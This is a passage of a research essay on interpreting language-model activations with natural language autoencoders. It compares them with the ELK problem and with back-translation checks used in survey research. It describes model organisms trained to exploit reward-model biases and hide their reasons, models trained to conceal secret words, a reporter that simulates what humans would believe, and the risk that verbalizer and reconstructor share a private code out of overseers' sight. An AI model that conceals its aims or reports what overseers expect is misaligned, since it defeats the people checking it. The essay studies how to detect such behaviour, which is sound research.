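The predictor could hardly get the footage right in such a case without representing the screen. In that sense it "knows" about the tampering. Christiano and colleagues list signs of knowledge, though they don't define it. One sign is that some feature of the predictor's computation reliably varies with the tampering, and that this makes the predictions more accurate.

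A reporter attached to the predictor answers questions using the predictor's internal computation, so that people can ask whether the diamond is really there. People can't grade answers about tampering they can't detect. The obvious plan is therefore to train the reporter on easy cases, where everyone can tell what happened, and hope that it keeps answering truthfully in hard ones.

At least two different reporters would answer every easy case correctly. The direct translator converts the predictor's state into human terms. If that state records what is at every point in space, the direct translator finds the diamond among those points and checks whether it is inside the vault. The human simulator uses only the plan and the footage, and works out what a person would conclude from them. Here is how each would answer "Is the diamond in the room?"

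| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody breaks in | The diamond | Yes | Yes |
| A clumsy thief takes the diamond | An empty pedestal | No | No |
| A skilled thief takes it and rigs the camera | The diamond | No | Yes |

The two translators give different answers only in the case of the skilled thief, which people can't label correctly. If that case were included in the training data with the wrong label, training would favour the human simulator, which gives the same wrong answer.

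The human simulator is an excellent translator by Nida's standard of equivalent effect, because it gives its readers, the people who label the footage, exactly the answers they would have given themselves. But Nida also required a translation to reflect the meaning of the source, and a colleague who knew Greek could check whether it did. In the vault example, nobody can read the source, so training can use only the readers' response.

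### Two routes from one picture of the world to another

The contrast can be put in symbols. Let *S* be the set of histories that a person can imagine for the vault, *P* the probability the person gives to each, and *O*(*s*) what people would observe if history *s* took place. The model has its own versions, *S*′, *P*′ and *O*′, which may describe the vault in quite different terms, such as the positions of atoms. Both start from the same observations ω, here the plan and the footage. Finally, let Answer(*q*, ·) be the way people answer a question *q* once they have decided how probable each history is. The human simulator then computes

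Answer(*q*, *P*(*s* | *O*(*s*) = ω)),

and the direct translator computes

Answer(*q*, *c*(*P*′(*s*′ | *O*′(*s*′) = ω))).

The bar means "given that". The function *c* is a correspondence that takes each history in the model's terms to the same history in human terms, so a theft behind a rigged camera remains a theft. The human simulator instead goes, in effect, from the model's history to the footage, and then from the footage to whatever a person would infer. A real diamond and a well-faked one produce the same footage, so both come out as "the diamond is there". A translator who watched the film of a Russian novel and retold the film in English would similarly lose whatever the film left out.

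Training often favours the simpler of two solutions that score equally well, and the human simulator may be the simpler one. Both reporters need a model of how people answer questions, and both can use the picture of the world already in the predictor. The human simulator must add *P* and *O*, the human picture, while the direct translator must add the correspondence *c*. The human picture stays the same size as the predictor grows, but *c* may keep growing, because a reporter that has to count the people in a room from the state of every atom needs a long series of definitions. People also look for simple accounts of what they observe, which should keep their picture compact, and no similar pressure keeps *c* short.

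This is a reason for concern but far from a proof. If the predictor's concepts are close to human ones, *c* may be little more than a glossary, and much shorter than a full model of how people think.

Even a perfect correspondence *c* loses information. If the model tracks particular bacteria and a person has only the concepts "healthy" and "sick", *c* reduces the model's detailed representation of an infection to "sick". Christiano and colleagues avoid this problem by considering only plain questions, such as whether the diamond is in the room, for which people already have adequate concepts.

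### Remedies that fail on paper

Christiano and colleagues test ideas in a kind of game. A "builder" proposes a way to train the reporter, and a "breaker" looks for any possible situation in which that training would produce a bad reporter.

One proposal is to use better-informed labels. An operator runs the vault, stages a theft to fool observers, and labels the footage truthfully. Suppose the camera's software has a hundred weaknesses that a person could discover. The operator exploits number 9, while an observer thinks of numbers 12, 17 and 90, checks them and finds nothing wrong. A reporter that simulates the observer gives the wrong answer and is penalized.

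The breaker replies with a reporter that simulates a more thorough person who checks all hundred weaknesses. This reporter passes every test the operator can set, but still fails when the AI system exploits an effect in the camera's transistors that no human understands. The builder can have AI assistants teach people more physics, but the breaker can then propose a reporter that simulates those better-educated people. Explaining a fact to people may also take far more computation than training a network to use it, so people might never catch up with the AI system.

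In another proposal, the builder penalises reporters for relying on late stages of the predictor's computation, because the human simulator needs the predicted footage, which comes last. The direct translator can answer earlier, as soon as the predictor has computed that a theft takes place.

This time the breaker imagines a thief who first rigs the camera to show the diamond for ever, and who will steal it only if nobody can find out. Once the camera is rigged, people will certainly believe the diamond is safe, but whether it will be stolen is still uncertain. A reporter can save effort by answering "yes" as soon as it finds either that the diamond will stay or that people will believe it has stayed. That shortcut may not make the reporter less accurate on the training data, and it brings back the behaviour that the penalty was supposed to prevent.

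Each counterexample shows only that a method could fail. Christiano and colleagues chose this strict standard because they wanted a method that works however capable the predictor becomes, and they acknowledge that simple training on easy questions may be good enough in practice. *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, a follow-up from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), where they worked, focuses on the difference between a model that predicts the diamond will stay and one that predicts it will only appear to stay.

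### Can a verbalizer pass without the activations?

Activation oracles closely resemble the ELK reporter because they also train on answers that people already know. An NLA's main training rewards reconstruction instead, but its warm start uses guesses that Claude makes from the text, which is rather like the human simulator's method.

To find out which kind of reporter they have trained, researchers need cases where they know what the model knows. In an early approach, published in 2023, Alex Mallen and colleagues trained "quirky" models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. Even when a model's output was wrong, simple classifiers could often recover the right answer from its activations. But a classifier only picks between prepared answers and doesn't put anything into words.

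Li and colleagues asked whether the usual tests of verbalizers can be answered without the activations. They tested the trained decoder from *LatentQA* and Patchscopes on six kinds of factual question, such as which currency a country uses. They also gave an ordinary copy of the same model the original text and the question, with no activations. With the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the trained decoder and the ordinary copy both averaged 64 per cent, and Patchscopes averaged 38. With a Ministral model of the same size, the ordinary copy averaged 68 per cent and the decoder 61.

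They then trained another model to reconstruct the text from the activations, and had an ordinary copy answer from this reconstruction. The copy did about as well as the decoder on most of the questions. So a verbalizer could pass these tests by recovering the text and answering from general knowledge. A high score on them is no evidence against this, though the results don't prove that verbalizers work this way.

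To separate the two possibilities, Li and colleagues trained models on three versions of a set of biographies of invented people. In the first, the facts suited the names, so a person's name gave a good hint of their nationality. In the second, the researchers shuffled the facts among the people. In the third, they made up the names and the facts, including foods and countries that don't exist. The decoder, which had never seen the biographies, named the right country 72 per cent of the time for the first version, 3 per cent for the second, and never for the third. On the shuffled version, its answers fitted the original facts better than the facts the model had learned, so they were evidently guesses based on the names.

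The reverse test paired a verbalizer that had learned the made-up facts with a target model that hadn't. The verbalizer should have had nothing to report from the target, but it gave the "right" favourite food 45 per cent of the time. A few of these answers may have been lucky guesses, since there weren't many possible answers.

These verbalizers differ from the human simulator because they report what the verbalizer, rather than a person, would believe after reading the text. The practical danger is much the same, since their answers are correct when the world is as one would expect but wrong when the model has learned something surprising, which is when an auditor most needs them. Not every method scored zero, however. Activation oracles got some answers right on the rebuilt version of this test.

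### Auditing a model with a concealed aim

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested NLAs on a harder task, auditing a model organism. This was a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that researchers had given the hidden aim of doing whatever it believes a reward model will score highly. (A reward model grades answers during training in place of human raters.) Researchers first trained it on made-up documents about a nonexistent Oxford paper that lists 52 biases all reward models supposedly share. They then trained it to act on 47 of these biases and conceal why. For instance, it puts chocolate into recipes and avoids telling users to see a doctor.

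*Auditing language models for hidden objectives* describes an earlier contest in which three of the four teams of people discovered the hidden aim. Success there depended heavily on access to the training data. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues wanted to know whether an auditor could succeed without it. Their auditor was an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6, chosen because it had no knowledge of the earlier contest. It could talk to the target, and in different runs it also had an NLA, an SAE, a search tool for the training data, or some combination of these. Neither the NLA nor the SAE had been trained on the invented documents.

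A run counted as a success only if the final report established that the model knew its biases were a documented phenomenon, so listing odd habits wasn't enough. Claude Opus 4.6 graded the reports, using instructions that two of the researchers had adjusted until its verdicts on 22 reports matched their own.

Agents with an NLA could find the root cause without any training data, which the researchers hadn't reliably seen with earlier tools. In a typical successful run, the agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, read the descriptions of the model's activations, and found a phrase such as "known reward model biases". The SAE didn't reliably help in any set-up. It had features for individual habits, including one for chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea that connects them.

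The NLA also raised the success rate of agents that could search all the training data. It gave no benefit when agents could search only the first-stage data, where the invented documents were, because they searched for "reward model" and found the documents almost at once. It also didn't help agents find significantly more of the odd habits. It mainly helped by linking a habit the agent had already noticed to the reason for it.

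The experiments by Li and colleagues raise a doubt about where the phrase came from. The verbalizer started as a copy of the model organism, so it had also learned about the Oxford paper and could have mentioned it whatever the activation contained. However, an NLA trained on a later layer, two-thirds of the way through the model, often mentioned particular biases but never reward models. If the verbalizer had only been repeating what it had already learned, the layer shouldn't have mattered so much. A more direct check would be to give the same verbalizer activations from an ordinary Haiku 3.5 and see whether it still mentions reward models.

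The doubt may not matter much to an auditor, since a copy's knowledge of the Oxford paper is also evidence about the original. But it does matter to anyone who wants to say what the model was representing when it added the chocolate. The layer result also poses a problem for real audits. The researchers chose a layer just before the model's midpoint because earlier work had located a feature for reward-model bias there, and someone auditing an unfamiliar model would have no such work to guide the choice.

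### Secret words that the verbalizer never learned

Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, largely avoid this doubt by using a verbalizer that doesn't share the secret. They worked with four public models and, for each, twenty variants trained to conceal a secret word such as "moon" or "flag". The NLA belonged to the original model, which had never learned to hide anything. They ran the same prompt *x* through both models and subtracted one activation from the other at the same position,

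Δ(*x*) = *h*(*x*; variant) − *h*(*x*; original),

then gave the difference to the verbalizer. The prompts had nothing to do with the secret words.

The descriptions named the secret word for most of the variants. Since some words might turn up in any description, the researchers also counted how often each variant's descriptions contained the other variants' words. "Book" appeared in the descriptions of nearly every variant, and "song" appeared fairly often, so recovering those two words is weak evidence. Most of the other words appeared mainly in the descriptions of their own variants.

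Further training improved the method. The researchers gave the verbalizer a bonus for naming the secret word in six of the variants, then tested it on seven others. For the smallest model, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen, the share of descriptions that named the right word rose from 9.2 to 35.8 per cent, while the rates for other variants' words mostly stayed below 2 per cent. For a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model, the share naming the right word rose only from 5.9 to 10.0 per cent.

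In Qwen, the bonus also made descriptions less likely to contain words such as "hint" or "secret", which had indicated that the variant was concealing something. An auditor would now find the hidden word more often but get fewer signs that the model was hiding it. In Gemma, words such as "hint" and "secret" became more common, so the effect isn't general.

The method did less well with secrets that can't be stated in one word. Blasi Núñez and colleagues also tested three Qwen variants whose training on narrow bad advice, such as risky financial tips, had led to broader misbehaviour. An auditing agent that read the NLA's descriptions scored 2.67 out of 5 on average for working out what the training had done. An agent that could only question the models scored 1.80, and two other activation-based methods scored 3.18 and 3.55. The NLA's descriptions tended to start with genre and format and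 mention the subject of the bad advice only in passing, and the agent mistook the remarks about genre for the main finding.

### More training, better reconstruction, worse answers

Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, looked for knowledge that nobody had planted in the model. They collected blog posts, old books and student essays with a record of the author's age group, the period of writing or the author's native language, and removed those that gave the answer away. Then they asked Qwen3-8B, a small public model, for these facts, using 32 different wordings. Under almost every wording, the model was more accurate when it read NLA descriptions of its own activations than when it read the text itself. It seems to pick up such facts to predict the next word, without being able to state them when asked.

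Another test concerned something that isn't in the text. The model saw thirty multiple-choice questions with the correct option marked, then one with a wrong option marked. When it gave a wrong answer, the researchers removed the mark and asked again to see whether the mark had caused the mistake. A judge model then had to work out whether it had, using the description of the activation at the mark.

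Scores on all the tests rose during the first 100 of 500 rounds of training. After that, some kept rising, while the score for the misleading mark levelled off, perhaps because activations contain little information about what the model would otherwise have done. Two scores fell even though reconstruction was still improving. One was for dating the books. The other was for a mathematics test in which the model had to answer immediately with a number, and the judge checked whether the description mentioned a plausible solution method. The scores are averages over twelve training runs, so a single unlucky run can't explain these trends.

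Bazzani and Mossing suggest that a description has limited room, and that longer training replaces facts useful to an auditor with facts that improve reconstruction more. If so, the best NLA for an audit may be one that stopped training early, and researchers can't use the FVE to decide when to stop.

They also tried rewarding the verbalizer for true claims. A judge compared each description with the text and several possible continuations, and claims about the model's inner state did not affect the score. When they did this throughout training, the descriptions became vague and hedged. Doing it only for 50 extra rounds at the end made checkable claims much more accurate, with no meaningful loss on most other tests.

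The exception was a test in which researchers add a concept that isn't in the text to the activations and see whether the description mentions it, where the score fell. This is only one score, and the drop may have another cause, but it fits Lek and colleagues' warning about supervision from the source text. A similar pull towards what people can check produces the human simulator in ELK.

### Knowledge that nobody planted

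Planting knowledge in a model lets researchers check a translator's answers, but it may also make the knowledge unusually easy to find. The secret words left traces even at positions before the user's message, where nothing in the conversation could have made them relevant. Training a model intensively on one narrow habit may well affect its activations almost everywhere. A fact a model picked up from a few scattered documents may be represented much more faintly, and only when it is relevant.

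Planted knowledge is also in human terms from the start. People wrote the list of secret words, and the documents about the Oxford paper are in English, so the correspondence *c* for these facts is about as simple as it could be. A successful audit of the chocolate recipes is therefore no evidence about the hard case in ELK, where the predictor's concepts match ours badly. Failure on planted knowledge is more informative, because a method that misses a secret that researchers repeatedly trained into a model will probably miss more weakly represented ones too.

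The facts about authors that Bazzani and Mossing used are an improvement because they arose in ordinary training. But people could still check them against records. Claude Opus 4.8, just by reading the text, also identified them much more accurately than Qwen3-8B did, so a reporter that simulated a very good reader would have passed.

The bank could set a stricter test using frauds that fooled its experts and came to light months later, when a thief confessed. If a reporter has never trained on these cases and still answers "fraud" from the model's activations, it isn't simulating the experts who were fooled. But it may be simulating a better-informed expert, and the bank can't test it on frauds that nobody has discovered.

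## What does translating back prove?

The bank can test a reporter only on frauds that somebody eventually discovered, but translating back needs no known answer. One person translates a text, another translates the result back, and anyone who reads the original language can compare the two versions. NLAs learn from a similar round trip, so what survey researchers have learned from fifty years of using this check is relevant to them.

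### A check for people who read one language

Suppose a psychologist needs her English questionnaire translated into Chamorro, a language of Guam, but can't check the translation because she reads only English. Brislin (1970), in *Back-Translation for Cross-Cultural Research*, recommended hiring two bilingual people. The first translates the English into Chamorro, and the second, who hasn't seen the English, translates the Chamorro back. The psychologist then compares the two English texts and notes any difference that would change the meaning, such as "hunger" where the original had "food". A match suggests that the Chamorro version is equivalent to the original.

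Brislin tried back-translation with 94 bilingual people at the University of Guam, who represented ten languages. Producing a Chamorro version of a personality questionnaire took three rounds of translation and back-translation and more than 200 hours. When Chamorro had no comparable wording, the team changed the English. Researchers can't do the same with an activation, because changing it would leave them translating a different activation.

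Back-translation became a standard check on questionnaires in nursing, marketing and international surveys. Dept remarks in *Why back translation is inadequate to assess quality in translated surveys* that people often forget Brislin also described its shortcomings. Brislin gave three reasons why the original English and the back-translation might match even though the translation between them is poor. The translators may both habitually pair words that aren't really equivalent, such as "friend" and the Spanish *amigo*. A skilled back-translator may work out the intended meaning of a clumsy translation and write that instead. Or the first translator may have kept the grammar of the original, which makes the text easy to translate back but useless for questioning people who speak only the target language.

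The check can also go wrong in the other direction, when a poor back-translator spoils a good translation.

### False alarms and hidden mistakes

Behr (2017), in *Assessing the use of back translation*, used records from the 2012 European Quality of Life Survey to examine how often such things happen. Other people first repeated the official comparison of the original questions with the back-translations, and they didn't consistently find the same flaws. Native speakers then checked the translations themselves. They found that back-translation had uncovered some real problems, but had also raised "quite a number of false alarms" and missed many other problems.

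Behr and Hanke (2019), in *Assessment of Questionnaire Translations*, give an example of each outcome from a German version. In the first, a question mentioned charities and their campaigning, and the translator used *Wahlkampf*, which means only election campaigning. The back-translation, "election campaigning", revealed the error. In the second, the translator of "I have felt downhearted and depressed" used *depressiv*, which sounds more like a diagnosis than "depressed" does in everyday English. The back-translation, "I've felt low and depressed", hid the problem because the English word covers both senses. In the third, the German for "a club, society or an association" was sound, but it came back as "an association, a collective or a federation", which looks like a mistake.

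After a false alarm, somebody has to spend time rechecking the translation, but a hidden mistake goes into the survey. Behr and Hanke prefer to have a team compare two independent translations and review them in the target language. They had not yet collected data to show that this works better, and it can't be done for activations because it requires people who can read both the original and the translation.

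### Two translators who learned together

An NLA removes one of these weaknesses. People comparing two English texts disagree about what counts as an error, but an NLA's error is the distance between two lists of numbers, which is the same whoever calculates it.

Back-translation also relies on the translators being independent. Brislin's two translators worked separately, but the verbalizer and the reconstructor are less independent because they are copies of one model and trained together. The reconstructor is like a back-translator who has seen the originals of thousands of pages previously translated by the same colleague. Such a pair could translate *enemigo* as "friend" and "friend" back as *enemigo*, and pass every test, because training rewards any habit they share.

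At the extreme, the two could develop a private code that only looks like English. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, expected to find one, because artificial agents that learn to communicate only with each other often settle on conventions no outsider shares. Denamganaï tested an NLA with public weights on 60 conversations. A language model not involved in the NLA's training reworded each description, keeping all its claims. Rewording moved the rebuilt activation a median of only 2.1 per cent as far as swapping in the description of a different activation did.

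Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion by paraphrasing descriptions and translating them into French, which reduced reconstruction accuracy only slightly. Reordering the snippets in a description also reduced it only slightly, and these losses didn't grow as training went on. The reconstructor therefore seems to rely mostly on the ordinary meaning of the text.

In 5 per cent of Denamganaï's cases, however, the rewording moved the rebuilt activation by more than a quarter of the distance to another activation's description. The wording doesn't show which rewordings will do this, so a human reader couldn't predict these false alarms. The rewriter was also the model whose activations the NLA describes, so it wasn't very independent.

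Scrambling the order of individual words in a description had a larger effect, 15.2 per cent. Denamganaï concludes that any convention the pair shares concerns word order. But the meaning of ordinary English also depends on word order, so a reader with no private code would have trouble with scrambled text too.

A reconstructor built for a different model is a better stand-in for an independent back-translator. Denamganaï reports that Audrey Anurin tried this and found that the descriptions remained usable, with a loss equal to roughly 20 to 60 per cent of the gain from trial-and-error training. So a reconstructor from outside the training can use some of the improvement, while the rest depends either on the reconstructor used in training or on differences between the two models.

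Brislin's point about keeping the grammar of the original also has a counterpart here. A translator who handed over the source text untranslated would pass a back-translation test perfectly, and the verbalizer could do something similar by copying out the prompt. Because the reconstructor is the first part of the same model, it could then rebuild the activation largely by reading the prompt again. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues saw descriptions that quote sentences of the prompt word for word. The verbalizer can't copy everything, because they limit descriptions to fewer than 500 tokens and use activations from longer texts. Anurin thinks much of the reconstruction accuracy comes from common-sense summaries of the prompt. Such a summary may be accurate, but readers who have the prompt learn nothing from it about how the model interpreted the text.

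### Picking out an activation without describing it

Even a perfectly independent reconstructor would leave a problem that Šekrst and Geld consider basic. Rebuilding an activation requires only enough information to identify it, which need not include what the activation does in the model.

A description of an activation might have two parts, one linking it to apologetic words such as "sorry" and the other explaining it as a decision to break bad news gently. The first part identifies the activation and may be enough for the reconstructor to rebuild it. The second part characterises the activation, which is what a safety researcher wants to know. Someone could delete the second part or replace it with a claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class. Either edit would affect the score only to the extent that it changed the rebuilt activation, regardless of whether the explanation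 was true.

Their other example reuses the prompt about the capital of the state containing Dallas. "The state where Dallas is" and "the Lone Star State" both refer to Texas, but only the first shows how Texas enters the computation, in which the model gets from Dallas to Texas to Austin. The second phrase is true of Texas but explains nothing about the model. For this example, Šekrst and Geld assume a reconstructor that responds only to what the two phrases have in common.

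Suppose, as an invented example, that all activations have length 1, so the squared error is 2 minus twice the cosine of the angle between the original and rebuilt activations. Suppose also that any description that picks out Texas gives a cosine of 0.9, and any that picks out California gives 0.6. The errors are then 0.2 and 0.8. If guessing the average activation also gives an error of 0.8, the scores are 1 − 0.2/0.8 = 0.75 for Texas and 1 − 0.8/0.8 = 0 for California.

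| Description | Claim about the activation's role | Error | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The state where Dallas is, which leads the model to Austin" | True | 0.2 | 0.75 |
| "The Lone Star State" | None | 0.2 | 0.75 |
| "The Lone Star State, which the model will ignore" | False | 0.2 | 0.75 |
| "The state where Oakland is, whose capital the model will name" | Right role, wrong state | 0.8 | 0 |

A real activation contains much more than Texas, as Šekrst and Geld acknowledge, and a real reconstructor would respond to the extra words, but that doesn't necessarily favor true descriptions. The prompt contains the word "capital", so the activation may carry some trace of it. The false description "the Lone Star State, whose capital the model has forgotten" might then raise the cosine to 0.92, which gives an error of 0.16 and a score of 0.80. It would beat plain "the Lone Star State" because it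 includes the word "capital".

The design of NLAs is another reason to take the argument seriously. An activation's effect depends on the layers after it, and the reconstructor is a copy of the model without those layers. It therefore can't run the rest of the computation, which would show whether Texas leads to Austin.

Still, the argument shows only that reconstruction can succeed without true descriptions. True claims might usually contain the words that help reconstruction most, and a high score would then be decent evidence that a description is true.

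### One false word

Denamganaï tested this for claims about the text of a conversation. The activations came from a small Qwen model, near the end of 40 real conversations with a chatbot. For each activation, the NLA's own description competed with alternatives. To score a candidate description *c* of an activation *h*, Denamganaï gave it to the reconstructor R and computed

score(*c*) = cos(R(*c*), *h*).

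The description whose rebuilt activation was closer to *h* won. The model that rebuilds activations has two advantages over a human reader. It was trained with the verbalizer, and its output can be compared with the actual activation.

| What the NLA's description competed with | How often it won (chance: 50%) |
|---|---|
| Descriptions of other activations | 100% (320 of 320) |
| The same description with one claim made false | 60.2% |
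| The same description with one word swapped mechanically | 48.0–50.9% |

So the descriptions identified their activations perfectly. Using a similar method, Chalnev had found that descriptions retrieved the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7 per cent of the time. Chalnev took this as a sign that the round trip was working, but not that the descriptions were good.

The result was barely better than chance against rivals with one false claim. The standard error was 6.7 percentage points over 35 conversations, and the 95 per cent interval runs from 47.1 to 72.8 per cent, which includes 50 per cent. There may be a weak preference for the original claims, since mechanical one-word swaps produced no preference. Rivals with two or four altered claims were not clearly easier to reject, although even these differed from the original by only a word or two.

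In one conversation, the description said that the user was asking about trademark compliance, and the rival changed "trademark" to "copyright". On average, rivals like this one increased the angle between the rebuilt activation and the original by 0.06 degrees. Light rewordings that kept every claim increased it by 1.78 degrees. Rewording a description without changing its claims therefore harms the reconstruction more than making a claim false while barely changing the wording.

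The contest depends only on which score is higher, so even the small effect expected from a single wrong word in a long description could decide it. If true claims had consistently led to even slightly higher scores, the original would have won nearly every time.

A more serious problem is that Denamganaï assumes the NLA's descriptions are true. A judge model confirmed that the rivals changed the meaning, but no one checked whether the original claims were true. Most of the claims that Lek and colleagues checked, from an NLA for a Qwen model of the same size, had no support in the text. If "trademark" was also made up, the contest was between two false claims, and the original should win half the time. Suppose only a fifth of the original claims were true. A perfect detector of truth would then pick the original in all of those contests and half of the others, or 60 per cent in total, which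 is almost exactly the observed figure.

The altered claims may have been true more often than that, because many concerned the general subject of the conversation. Somebody could check them against the conversations and repeat the count with only the true ones. Until then, we can't use the 60.2 per cent to judge how sensitive the reconstructor is to truth. The activation at the end of a conversation may also no longer contain the difference between trademark and copyright, in which case no reconstructor could have found it.

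Other evidence supports Denamganaï's conclusion without relying on this assumption. For example, the NLA that Zhang and Turner started from false summaries reconstructed activations nearly as well as an ordinary NLA.

### Removing a claim instead of changing it

The best evidence that a description's truth affects the reconstruction comes from Fraser-Taliente and colleagues. They sorted the claims in their descriptions into true and false, then deleted the claims one at a time and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. Deleting true claims did more damage than deleting false ones. Among the false claims, deleting those related to the text did more damage than deleting the rest. Both patterns were noisy, and the researchers consider the reconstructor only a weak check on any single claim.

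Šekrst and Geld interpret these results as showing that the score measures how close a description is to the text. If it measured truth, they argue, a false claim near the subject would lower the score as much as an unrelated false claim. True claims score best only because they are usually the closest to the text.

Their interpretation fits the results, but this test can't distinguish closeness from partial truth. The false claim about the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, for instance, still correctly conveys that the passage is about Korean historical records, so deleting the claim removes that information along with the mistake.

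This also explains how deletion can favour true claims when substitution hardly does. Deleting "trademark" removes the information that the conversation is about intellectual property, but replacing it with "copyright" keeps nearly all of that information. Deletion therefore mostly measures how much a claim contributes to the reconstruction, while substitution measures whether it matters that the claim is true.

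Denamganaï suggests a stricter version of the deletion test. If the reconstructor is sensitive to truth, deleting a false claim should raise the score, not just lower it less than deleting a true claim would. Nobody has yet run this test on claims about what the model is doing, because the text can't show which of those claims are true.

### Reading a pass and a failure

A low score shows that this reconstructor couldn't rebuild the activation from this description. The verbalizer may have left something out, or the description may be good but unlike anything the reconstructor was trained on. Rewording the description can help distinguish these cases. If the score recovers, the fault was in the reconstruction. If the score stays low after several rewordings and with a second reconstructor, the description is probably missing something.

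A high score shows that the description distinguishes the activation from most others, at least for a reader like the reconstructor. If the score stays high after an outsider rewords the description, the information is probably in the plain meaning of the words. Neither result shows that any particular sentence in the description is true.

Suppose a description of an activation in the bank's model reads "Request to move money out of a relative's account; the model refuses because it suspects a pretext." A high score is good evidence that the activation concerns such requests, since few other activations would fit, but it is very little evidence for the stated reason. The score might be almost as high if the sentence ended "because the account belongs to someone else", and the customer's complaint may depend on which reason is correct.

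### Training against rivals

Denamganaï traces the weakness to the training objective, which compares each description with one activation and never with a competing description. The proposed repair is to add competitors. A typical penalty of this kind, for a true description *c*₀ and rivals *c*₁, *c*₂ and so on, is

max(0, γ − score(*c*₀) + highest rival score),

where γ is the lead that the true description should have. With γ = 0.05, a true description at 0.927 and a rival at 0.926 incur a penalty of 0.049. The penalty disappears once the true description leads by 0.05, so the reconstructor has to learn to react to "copyright" when the conversation was about trademarks.

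Denamganaï hasn't trained such an NLA yet, but sees a hint that some of the necessary information is already available. A small classifier that reads the reconstructor's output scored 0.903 at telling original descriptions from altered ones, while the usual cosine scored 0.533 and chance is 0.5. However, the alterations were rewordings meant to preserve the meaning, so the classifier may have learned to recognise the verbalizer's style, which wouldn't help detect false claims.

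Obtaining descriptions that researchers know to be true is harder. If they use the verbalizer's own text, as in the experiment, the penalty will train the reconstructor to favor claims made up by the verbalizer over those made up by others. Researchers can first check claims about the conversation, but then training rewards only claims they can confirm from it. Lek and colleagues warned that this would draw descriptions away from what the activation contains.

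Denamganaï suggests getting round this by adding different personas to the model's activations for a single conversation, so that two internal states share the same text. A description that is true of one state would be a false rival for the other, and nobody could tell from the conversation which description fit which state. Researchers would still need independent evidence that the model had taken on the intended persona. They would also need to check that the altered activations weren't too unlike those the verbalizer was trained on.

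## What other tests work when nobody knows both languages?

Translating back compares one text with another, or an activation with a rebuilt one. People who need a translation for a job can test it by using it to do the job. In an experiment published in 1973, Sinaiko and Brislin gave crews of three men translated instructions for adjusting part of a helicopter's engine and counted their mistakes. They called this performance testing.

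The adjustment had 12 steps. American sergeants who taught the subject graded each step as error-free, a minor error if the crew corrected its own mistake, or a major error if the crew got stuck or the sergeants had to step in. The Vietnamese crews had all just finished the US Army's course in helicopter repair. Some worked from the English manual and the rest from one of three translations. For the "supervised" version, two translators with glossaries of technical terms worked separately, reviewed each other's drafts and agreed on a joint text, which a Vietnamese linguist then revised. A freelance translator produced another version with the same glossaries but no reviewer, and a translator at a commercial agency produced the third without glossaries or a reviewer.

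| Instructions | Crews | Steps without error | Major errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised translation | Vietnamese | 73.1% | 5.6% |
| Freelance translation | Vietnamese | 40.3% | 4.2% |
| Commercial translation | Vietnamese | 11.0% | 37.0% |
| English original | Vietnamese | 40.7% | 20.6% |
| English original | American | 73.2% | 0.0% |

The Vietnamese crews worked almost as accurately as the Americans when they used the supervised translation. They did much worse with the commercial translation than with the English manual, and the figures leave out a crew that couldn't follow the text at all. Yet two bilingual readers, one an expert in helicopter maintenance, had called the commercial translation "pretty good".

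With only six crews per condition and one task, the exact percentages could easily have been different, but a gap between 73 and 11 per cent is unlikely to be luck. For anyone working on activations, the most useful result is that even bilingual readers can approve a bad translation, because someone reading for sense doesn't have to decide which part to turn and how far. Nobody can read both an activation and English, so activations don't even have bilingual judges. The sergeants could test the translation without knowing any Vietnamese, by inspecting the engine.

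### Questions that a good translation should answer

Knowledge testing is cheaper because it needs no helicopter. Sixty-eight Vietnamese airmen each read one of three translations of a maintenance manual and answered ten questions about it, such as who maintains the power train. They could look back at the text, so memory didn't matter. The average scores were 6.1, 4.3 and 2.6, in the same order as a Vietnamese linguist's ranking of the translations. Every reader should get full marks if the translation is good, whereas a school exam is meant to separate strong pupils from weak ones. Even the best of the three translations fell well short of full marks.

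Researchers still test translation this way. In *Ouvia* (2026), a study of speech translation, two people role-play an exchange that starts with a recorded passage of 40 to 60 words containing key information such as names or quantities. The exchange can succeed "as long as people get the information they want". But the researchers also hire a bilingual person to check the translation independently.

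Many tests of NLAs are knowledge tests, in which a judge model answers questions from the description alone. Bazzani and Mossing include one in which the description should reveal that a model has silently made something up. Like the airmen's test, these tests have the weakness that a reader may know an answer without the translation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concede that a language model given the full text would probably do well on all their questions. They therefore use the scores only to compare NLAs, and don't claim that an NLA is the best way to find the answers.

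Knowledge tests do expose empty descriptions. "The model is processing text" is true of every activation and would help nobody answer a question. Denamganaï measures how informative a claim *c* is by

*I*(*c*) = −log μ(*c*),

where μ(*c*) is the share of activations that the claim is true of. With logarithms to base 2, a claim that is true of every activation scores 0, and one that is true of one activation in 1,024 scores 10 bits. A verbalizer should aim for claims that are both true and informative, since either is easy to achieve alone.

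Denamganaï also separates claims about the conversation, claims about the activation itself, and claims about the model's whole computation, including any plans or intentions. Researchers can read the conversation, so they can write an answer key for claims about it. To write one for the other two kinds, they would have to know what information the model has. They need something like the helicopter to test claims about what a model is doing.

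### Editing a description and watching the model

The model can serve the same role as the helicopter. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the "Texas" features with "California" ones in the Dallas prompt, Claude answered "Sacramento". Šekrst and Geld treat this as the best standard available, because the test doesn't depend on the explanation it is testing. They caution that the features belong to the substitute network, so the explanation is about the substitute. But the answer "Sacramento" came from the original model, and if the substitute had misrepresented the computation, its predictions about the original would probably have failed.

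With an NLA, researchers can set up a similar experiment by editing English. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.6 to complete a rhyming couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model usually ended the second line with "rabbit", and the description of its activation at the line break already mentioned one. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" throughout the description, along with "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They gave both versions to the reconstructor and subtracted one rebuilt activation from the other. If Δ is this difference and *h* is the model's own activation at the line break, they replaced *h* with

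*h*′ = *h* + *k*‖*h*‖ · Δ / ‖Δ‖,

where *k* sets the strength of the change. At *k* = 0.5 and above, "rabbit" disappeared, and the model rhymed with "mouse" or "house" about equally often.

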